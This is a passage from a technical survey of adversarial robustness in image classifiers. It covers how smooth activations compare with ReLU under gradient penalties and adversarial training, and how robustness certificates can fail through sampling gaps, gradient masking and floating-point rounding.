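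*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) estimates its penalty from such finite differences because, it says, differentiating twice is slow for large networks. It reports results competitive with adversarial training, and its ImageNet models took 33 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues nevertheless say that no gradient penalty before theirs had been competitive on ImageNet.

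### Changing only the second derivative

Replacing ReLU with GELU changes the network's outputs as well as its curvature, so we can't tell from the ResNet-50 experiment which change helped. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) separates the two effects for a different penalty, $\rho\|\nabla_\theta L\|$, on the gradient with respect to the parameters, which people use to improve accuracy on new images rather than robustness.

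Following the gradient of this penalty requires the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta^2 L = J^\top H_z J + \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} \nabla_\theta^2 z_k.$$

Here $z_k$ are the network's scores, $J$ contains their first derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $H_z$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. The first part uses only first derivatives of the network, while the second uses its second derivatives. Most terms in the second part contain the second derivative of the activation, which the software sets to zero for ReLU.

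Without the penalty, ResNet-50 reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet with either activation. Accuracy increased with GELU as the penalty grew to $\rho = 0.1$, but decreased with ReLU over a similar range.

Dauphin and colleagues then changed only what the software returns as the second derivative. Their "augmented ReLU" has the same outputs and slopes as ReLU, but instead of zero, its second derivative is a bell curve with area 1. With the penalty, it performed nearly as well as GELU. Their "diminished GELU" has the same outputs and slopes as GELU but a second derivative of zero, and it performed about as badly as ReLU. This is strong evidence that the missing curvature caused the difference, because the augmented network still had all its kinks.

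They also varied the width of the curved region with the activation $x\Phi(\beta x)$, which is GELU for $\beta = 1$ and approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Ordinary training gave about the same accuracy for every $\beta$, but with the penalty, accuracy fell as $\beta$ increased. For large $\beta$ it was lower than with ReLU, although the activation is smooth.

The softplus table shows why concentrating curvature in a narrow strip can be harmful. If pre-activations have a density of 0.4 near zero, the average second derivative is about 0.4 for any large $\beta$. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, however, only 0.24% of the pre-activations fall in the strip that has most of the curvature, where the second derivative can reach 250. A mini-batch therefore gives a very noisy estimate of the average. ReLU's computed second derivative is always zero, so its estimate has no noise but is wrong.

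Sharpness-aware minimization, a related training method, worked with both activations. It first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes an ordinary gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. The step crosses kinks, so the new gradient reflects the changes in slope at those kinks. Adversarial training similarly moves the input a finite distance before it computes a gradient. This probably explains why the choice of activation made so little difference to adversarial training on ResNet-50.

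### Smooth Adversarial Training

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) had already found a much larger difference for adversarial training. They also trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using one-step PGD with changes of at most 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and tested the networks with 200-step PGD.

In their first experiment, they always used ReLU to compute the network's outputs, but sometimes used the slope of softplus with $\beta = 10$ during backpropagation for the attack, the parameter update, or both.

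| Slope in the attack | Slope in the update | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Softplus | ReLU | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| ReLU | Softplus | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Softplus | Softplus | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Softplus slopes made attacks stronger during training. Using them in a one-step attack on already trained ReLU networks also lowered accuracy, from 16.9% to 12.9% for a normally trained network and from 48.7% to 48.0% for an adversarially trained one. Softplus slopes improved the parameter update more than they improved the attack.

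The softplus gradient, though incorrect, works better than the correct one because it takes into account that a small change could switch a unit on. For $\beta = 10$, the slope of softplus at $x$ is the average slope of ReLU when we add random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.18 to $x$. A unit with a pre-activation of $-0.05$ therefore has a ReLU slope of 0 but a softplus slope of 0.38. The averaging attack on k-WTA also took such changes into account.

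This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the kink, because softplus also changes the slope around it. With $\beta = 10$, the slope changes by more than 0.05 wherever the pre-activation is within 0.29 of zero, which includes nearly a quarter of pre-activations if they have a standard normal distribution. The benefit could come from using information about this whole neighbourhood, so we can't attribute it to the single point where the derivative is missing.

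Xie and colleagues gained more by also using smooth activations to compute the outputs. Accuracy under attack rose to 38.7% with the same softplus and to 42.3% with SiLU, which was also slightly more accurate than ReLU without an attack. To check whether the gain came from these activations' non-zero outputs for negative inputs, they designed a smooth activation that is exactly zero there, and it reached 40.3% under attack. Even these networks weren't smooth everywhere, because ResNet-50 contains a max-pooling layer.

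They also tested ELU, an activation whose kink has an adjustable size. It equals $x$ for positive $x$ and $\alpha(e^x - 1)$ for negative $x$, so its slope jumps from $\alpha$ to 1 at zero. Accuracy under attack was 41.1% at $\alpha = 1$, where there is no jump, 40.8% at $\alpha = 1.2$, and 33.2% at $\alpha = 2$. CELU, which has the same lower limit of $-\alpha$ but no jump, still had 40.6% at $\alpha = 2$. A small kink in every unit therefore did almost no harm compared with a large one, although the non-smooth points have measure zero in both cases. The comparison isn't perfect, because a larger $\alpha$ also makes ELU steeper for negative inputs near zero.

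SiLU's advantage over ReLU was 9.3 points in Xie and colleagues' experiment, but only 1.8 in a later one by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. The later experiment used three attack steps in training instead of one and started from a trained network. The extra steps probably don't fully explain the smaller gap, since adding a second step improved Xie and colleagues' ReLU network by only 0.6 points. Training that network for twice as long reduced its training loss but lowered its accuracy under attack by 1.8 points, which suggests overfitting.

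### Shape, width and tuning

*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) studied this overfitting with ResNet-18 on CIFAR10. The table gives accuracy under PGD at the end of training and at the best earlier point, chosen using separate validation images. LiSHT is the smooth function $x \tanh x$.

| Activation | Training images, end | Test images, end | Test images, best point |
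|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.27 | 47.21 | 50.31 |
| ReLU | 82.46 | 49.25 | 51.06 |
| GELU | 65.45 | 49.31 | 50.15 |
| SiLU | 56.15 | 48.91 | 49.41 |

SiLU overfitted much less than ReLU, but mainly because it fitted the training images less well. When each network is taken at its best checkpoint, ReLU is the most robust of the four activations. On CIFAR-100, SiLU was 5.5 points better than ReLU at the end of training, but the two were nearly equal at their best checkpoints. Smooth activations can therefore appear more robust because the ReLU network was trained for too long.

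Smoothness was neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent overfitting. LiSHT is smooth but overfitted the most, while Singla and colleagues found that LeakyReLU, which has a kink, didn't overfit when its two slopes were close enough. The total change in slope fits these results better than smoothness does. It is 0.7 for a LeakyReLU with a slope of 0.3 for negative inputs, 1 for ReLU, and 2 for LiSHT, whose slope goes from $-1$ to 1. But the total change doesn't explain why SiLU and GELU overfit less than ReLU, since their slopes also go from 0 to 1 overall. Their slopes change gradually, which probably helps.

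The best smoothing width depends on the training data. In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) adversarially trained a wide convolutional network on CIFAR10 and six million additional generated images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 59.27% with ReLU and 49.14% with ordinary softplus ($\beta = 1$). When the network learned a single $\beta$ for all its activations, softplus reached 60.94%. Learning $\beta$ improved softplus by almost 12 points but put it less than 2 points ahead of ReLU.

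Their best activation, a variant of SiLU with a second adjustable number that controls its outputs at negative inputs, reached 61.96%. Dai and colleagues recommend high but finite curvature, and Singla and colleagues low curvature. These recommendations may be compatible, because with millions of extra images there is less overfitting to prevent, so an activation that limits how well the network fits its training data would mostly do harm.

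Other comparisons on CIFAR10 also found small or inconsistent effects. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that SiLU improved robustness by 0.8 points without extra images and 1.13 with them. The other smooth activations didn't help consistently. The paper calls ReLU "a good choice", though its best network used SiLU. Xie and colleagues found that SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU on CIFAR10, even on the training images.

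Tuning can change how activations rank. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) tuned the strength of weight decay separately for each activation. They found that smooth activations work well only if weight decay excludes batch normalization's learnable parameters. After this tuning, ReLU did better than the smooth activations for most combinations of dataset and network size, but SiLU did better than ReLU on CIFAR10 with longer training and weight averaging.

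Huang and colleagues recommend a network design that uses ReLU. With their standard adversarial training, their largest network had 56.29% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR10, compared with 52.80% for a conventional network with almost twice as many parameters. Changing the rest of the architecture improved accuracy more than most of the activation swaps above. On ImageNet, the most robust models that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues knew of in 2024 were adversarially trained Swin transformers. Their success is weak evidence about the effect of kinks, because they differ from ReLU networks in many ways besides their activations.

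### How to isolate the kink

We could test whether ReLU's missing derivative at zero itself does harm by adversarially training networks with softplus at $\beta = 1$, 10, 100 and so on up to $10^6$, and comparing them with a ReLU network. At $\beta = 10^6$, softplus is still smooth, but it differs from ReLU by at most $7 \times 10^{-7}$, and only about two in a million pre-activations would fall in the strip with most of the curvature.

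If the problem is a missing derivative at one point, this network should be clearly more robust than the ReLU network. If the width of the curved region matters instead, the two should be about equally robust, and any benefit should appear only at moderate $\beta$. The results with $x\Phi(\beta x)$ make the second outcome more likely.

A second experiment could explain why the input-gradient penalty failed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ReLU network could use the augmented second derivative from Dauphin and colleagues, which leaves the network's outputs and input gradients unchanged. If accuracy under AutoAttack then rises from 7% to nearly 30%, the missing curvature was the cause. If accuracy stays low, the cause is more likely to be the shape of the activation or the training settings.

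Both experiments would need the learning rate and weight decay tuned separately for each activation, and the second would also need this for the penalty strength. They should report results for both the best and last checkpoints of each run, and repeat the training from several random starts, because many published differences are only one or two percentage points.

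## Do robustness certificates hold at the points their analysis leaves out?

An attack can fail even when an error exists. A robustness certificate is a proof that the perturbation ball around an input contains no errors. It must cover every point in the ball, including the kinks, but many certificates rely on gradients, which don't exist at kinks. This gap is harmless in exact arithmetic. Certificates fail because of steep regions with tiny but positive volume, and because of rounding.

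### From gradients to a certified radius

Let $g(x)$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of one other class. Suppose $g$ never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$. If $g(x)$ is positive, it stays positive under every perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{g(x)}{L}.$$

With several wrong classes, the certified radius is the smallest of these quotients. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and note that $L$ only has to be valid near $x$. If $L$ is valid within distance $R$ of $x$, the certificate extends to $R$ at most.

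For a smooth function, $L$ is the largest length of the gradient. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, prove that for functions with kinks it is enough to look at the points where the gradient exists. We can even leave out any further null set, so on a convex open set

$$L = \operatorname{ess\,sup}_x \|\nabla g(x)\|.$$

To see why, call the right-hand side $M$, and let $N$ be the null set of points where the gradient is missing or longer than $M$. We want to show that $g$ changes by at most $M$ per unit of length on the segment between two points. The segment could lie entirely in $N$, for instance if it runs along a kink. But by Fubini's theorem, almost every parallel copy of the segment meets $N$ only in a set of length zero. On such a copy, the change in $g$ is the integral of its slope, so it is at most $M$ times the length.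 We can choose these copies as close to the original segment as we like, and $g$ is continuous, so the same bound holds on the original. Conversely, $M$ can't exceed $L$, because the length of a gradient is a limit of ratios of the change in $g$ to distance, and these ratios are at most $L$.

For example, take

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 2 - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

at the input $(0, 0)$, where both units are at their kinks. Backpropagation with $\text{ReLU}'(0) = 0$ returns a zero gradient there, which might suggest that no small perturbation matters. But the longest gradient nearby is $(-3, -4)$, which has length 5, so the certified radius is $2/5 = 0.4$. This is exactly right, since moving by 0.4 in the direction $(3, 4)$ brings $g$ to zero. If the attacker can instead change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, we measure the gradient by the sum of its absolute values. That gives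 $L = 7$ and a certified $\varepsilon$ of $2/7 \approx 0.29$.

The theorem can fail if the set isn't convex or the function isn't Lipschitz. Jordan and Dimakis state it for any open set, but their proof integrates along the segment between two points, so the segment has to lie in the set. For example, a function that is 0 on the interval from 0 to 1 and 1 on the interval from 2 to 3 has slope zero everywhere, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. Perturbation balls are convex, so this doesn't affect certificates. Cantor's function shows why the function has to be Lipschitz, since it is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, yet its slope is zero almost everywhere. ReLU networks are Lipschitz, but the gradients of k-WTA networks can't certify robustness because those networks aren't.

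### When backpropagation supplies the gradients

Software that looks for the longest gradient uses backpropagation, which can be wrong at kinks. Jordan and Dimakis give the example

$$2x - \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x),$$

which equals $x$. PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at $x = 0$, so maximizing the computed slope gives $L = 2$ instead of 1 and halves the certified radius.

This kind of error is always conservative, because backpropagation returns the true gradient at almost every input, so the largest value it returns anywhere is at least the essential supremum. This holds only if the maximum is taken over all real inputs, not just machine numbers. In the earlier program whose gradient is wrong at every machine number, setting $\kappa = 1$ makes the computed slope 0 at all of them.

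For most networks the maximum is exactly right. Jordan and Dimakis say that a network with $d$ inputs is in general position if the boundaries of any $k$ units meet only in pieces of dimension $d - k$, and the boundaries of more than $d$ units never meet. The network in the example isn't in general position, because it has one input and two of its units share a kink. For networks in general position, they prove that backpropagation returns an element of the Clarke subdifferential at every input, for any $\text{ReLU}'(0)$ between 0 and 1. The networks that aren't in general position form a null set in parameter space, but this set includes most networks without biases, because all their units are at their kinks when the input is zero.

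Finding the longest gradient is still hard. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Jordan and Dimakis prove that no fast algorithm can even approximate $L$ well for all ReLU networks. Their exact method, which uses mixed-integer programming, took about 69 seconds on average for networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7 and have three hidden layers of 20 units.

### Steep regions that sampling misses

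A method that needs less computation is to compute the gradient at many random points of the ball and take the longest. Random points avoid the kinks with probability one, which is harmless because, as we have just seen, kinks don't matter. But they can also miss regions where the gradient is longer than at any sampled point.

Suppose $g$ is 1 between $-1$ and 0.5, falls to $-1$ over a width of $10^{-6}$, and stays at $-1$. Its Lipschitz constant is two million. A random point in the interval from $-1$ to 1 lands on the steep part with probability $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so there is only a 5% chance that any of 100,000 samples lands there. If none does, every sampled slope is zero and the estimated radius is infinite, even though the network is wrong on a quarter of the interval. Checking the labels of four random inputs, instead of the gradients, would probably have revealed this.

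Weng and colleagues' method, CLEVER, tries to correct for the steep points that sampling misses. It draws many batches of random points, records the largest gradient norm in each batch, and uses extreme value theory to estimate the upper limit of these maxima. This can work if the steepest points are rare extremes of a pattern visible in the samples, but it can't account for a steep region that the samples give no evidence of.

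Jordan and Dimakis compared several methods with their exact method on the digit networks. The last column follows from the errors because the certified radius is inversely proportional to $L$.

| Method | Type of result | Average error in $L$ | Radius relative to the exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest of the sampled gradients | Lower bound | −42% | 1.72 |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | 1.59 |
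| Mixed-integer programming | Exact | 0% | 1 |
| FastLip | Upper bound | +63% | 0.61 |
| Product of the layers' norms | Upper bound | +213% | 0.32 |

CLEVER was only slightly better than taking the longest sampled gradient, and its estimate gave a radius 59% larger than the exact Lipschitz constant supports. On networks trained on synthetic data, it instead overestimated $L$ by 28%, so a constant correction factor can't fix it. The upper bounds on $L$ give radii that are valid but smaller than necessary.

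Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, shows that the error can be as large as we like. His example rounds each pixel up to the nearest multiple of $1/255$ before the input reaches the network, which can be any vulnerable one. Rounding hardly changes the network's predictions but makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats the network as constant. CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and rounding isn't Lipschitz, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp to make the function Lipschitz. If the ramps are narrow enough, random samples still almost never land on one.

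The ramps have to be very narrow. If they take up a thousandth of each step, about 95% of random images with 3,072 pixel values have at least one value on a ramp. If they take up a billionth, only about three in a million do. The true $L$ grows as the ramps narrow, so the theorem about the essential supremum remains correct while the estimate gets worse.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) responds by combining CLEVER with BPDA, which treats the slope of the rounding step as 1. This handles gradient masking when the evaluator knows which component causes it. Goodfellow's broader concern is that numerical problems can also hide gradients by accident, and CLEVER's output does not show when this has happened.

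### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, does produce certificates from random samples. It does this by changing the classifier. Given any classifier $h$, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value, and returns the class that $h$ is most likely to give. If that class has probability $p > \frac{1}{2}$, the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

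$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function $\Phi$.

The proof assumes the worst possible $h$. The region where $h$ gives a different answer has probability $1 - p$. Moving the input also moves the noise, which can make this region more probable. Of all regions with probability $1 - p$, the one whose probability grows most is a half-space in the direction of the move, because the shifted noise is densest there relative to the original noise. Its boundary is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original input, so its probability reaches one half only after the input has moved that far.

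The formula depends on $h$ only through a probability under Gaussian noise, and changing $h$ on a null set doesn't change this probability. The same certificate applies if $h$ has kinks or jumps. The earlier classifier that errs at every rational point has no robustness, but its smoothed version is as robust as it would be without those errors.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$, and with $p = 0.99$ it is 1.16. Large radii require a lot of noise. To certify a radius of 0.5 with $p = 0.99$, we need $\sigma \approx 0.21$. For a CIFAR10 image, this noise has a length of about 12, and $h$ has to classify 99% of the noisy images correctly. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 allows a change of only about 2/255 per pixel value if the attacker spreads it evenly over all 3,072 values.

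We can't compute $p$ exactly, so we estimate it from samples, and the certificate has a small probability $\alpha$ of being wrong. Suppose all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. With $\alpha = 0.001$, we can conclude that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$, which gives a radius of $3.8\sigma$. Doubling this radius would take about $5 \times 10^{14}$ copies. Sampling works here because the certificate depends only on an average, and an error region too small to show up in the samples can change the average only slightly, even though it can change the largest gradient by any amount.

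### Certificates for a network that no computer runs

The certificates discussed so far assume exact arithmetic. Rounding can invalidate a certificate by introducing errors into the calculation of either the certificate itself or the network's output.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, studied rounding errors in the certified radius. For a linear classifier, the radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary, so if rounding makes the computed radius even slightly too large, the certified ball may contain a misclassified input. They found such inputs for about half of the random linear classifiers they tested in high dimensions. However, they also measured the perturbations in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can understate their length. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on the length instead, they found such inputs for about 5%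 of the classifiers.

On an ordinary ReLU network, they also found misclassified inputs within the verified distance for 16% of the MNIST images they tried. For randomized smoothing the rate was up to 21%, although the method's stated failure probability was 0.1%. In both cases they measured the perturbation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

These results are less serious than they sound for a user who wants protection from visible changes, because the perturbations were typically just inside the certified radius, in one example by an amount in the 13th decimal place. A certified radius of 0.3 that should have been 0.2999999999999 is still useful. But Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers for which the error reached about 1,000, so subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius doesn't solve the problem.

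Their fix is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and always rounds outward. With two decimal places, $1/3$ becomes the interval from 0.33 to 0.34, and a certificate for a margin of 1 and $L = 3$ would report the lower bound, 0.33. This reduced the success rate against random linear classifiers to zero. Zhou and colleagues use the same technique, with adjustable precision, to compute reliable upper bounds on Lipschitz constants. They note that Jordan and Dimakis's method is exact in theory but runs in floating-point arithmetic.

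Even a correctly calculated radius certifies the network only in real arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, examined a verifier that decides exactly whether a ball contains an error, and therefore leaves no safety margin. If we gradually darken an image until the verifier no longer certifies it, the smallest classification margin in the ball just before that point is positive but extremely small. Rounding in the network can make it negative. On MNIST and CIFAR10, Jia and Rinard found certified images of this kind with misclassified neighbours inside the ball. Different implementations of the same convolution had different rounding errors, so each needed its own examples.

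Rounding, not kinks, caused the certificate to fail. When Jia and Rinard changed one pixel value by up to $10^{-6}$, the output fluctuated irregularly although no ReLU switched on or off. The real-number network was linear over this range, so the fluctuations came entirely from rounding. The proof covers every machine number, even though these numbers form a null set, but the computer evaluates a slightly different function at those points.

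That function depends on the hardware. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ is 0, because $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, whereas $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$ is 1. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that interval arithmetic doesn't protect against this. If the interval is computed in the second order, no rounding occurs and it contains only the correct value 1, but a device that uses the first order returns 0.

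Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but change their predictions on devices with a particular precision or order of operations. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the outputs of these networks correctly. Zombori and colleagues had earlier exploited numerical errors in a verifier's solver. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would address those errors, but it wouldn't help against the networks of Szász and colleagues, because the verifier correctly analyzes the function the network computes in exact arithmetic, while the device computes a different one.

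### Adding the rounding error to the certificate

Certificates based on upper bounds for $L$ usually have slack, which might absorb the rounding error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions. He found false certificates for all three image networks, but only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, he searched for misclassified 8-bit images near certified test images and found none.

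This changed when he altered the weights so that large numbers cancelled in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors in practice. A certifier that assumes real arithmetic can't distinguish the altered networks from the originals. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy and kept the same Lipschitz constants, yet at the usual radii, at least 0.25% of the certificates were now false on MNIST, 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 7.9% on CIFAR10.

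A larger $L$ wouldn't help, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. If two inputs $10^{-8}$ apart have outputs $10^{-6}$ apart, the slope between them is 100, even if the real network is almost flat. Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real network and subtracts the rounding errors separately. The certificate for a perturbation of length up to $\varepsilon$ requires

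$$\hat g(x) - L\varepsilon - E_0 - E_\varepsilon > 0,$$

where $\hat g(x)$ is the computed margin, $E_0$ bounds its rounding error at $x$, and $E_\varepsilon$ bounds the rounding error anywhere in the ball. We need both because the Lipschitz bound applies only to the real network. The argument goes from the computed margin at $x$ to the real one, then to the real margin at the perturbed input, and finally to the computed margin there.

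Suppose the margin is 2, $L = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Subtracting $L\varepsilon$ from the margin leaves 0.5. If each of the two rounding errors is at most 0.001, the certificate holds with 0.498 to spare. If someone has manipulated the weights so that each error can reach 0.3, the result is $-0.1$ and the certifier does not issue a certificate.

Murray calculates the error bounds by tracking the largest possible rounding error through the network layer by layer, and checks that no number becomes too large to represent. The bounds hold for any order of addition within a layer, which removes one of the ambiguities that Szász and colleagues describe. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that he had shown to be false. In 32-bit arithmetic, it lost few valid certificates except on CIFAR10, where he recovered most of the loss by measuring how far the 32-bit network's values were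 from those of a 64-bit copy. In 16-bit arithmetic, the bounds are too loose to be useful.

Murray's method covers fully connected networks whose activation functions add no rounding error, such as ReLU. It excludes sigmoid and tanh, so here ReLU is easier to certify than these smooth functions, despite its kink. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

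There are two other ways to close the gap between the proof and the network as it runs on a computer. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which avoid floating-point numbers, so that a verifier can analyse the same arithmetic that the device performs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead applies general program-checking tools to the code that implements a network. These tools can account for the details of floating-point arithmetic but have had difficulty with large networks.
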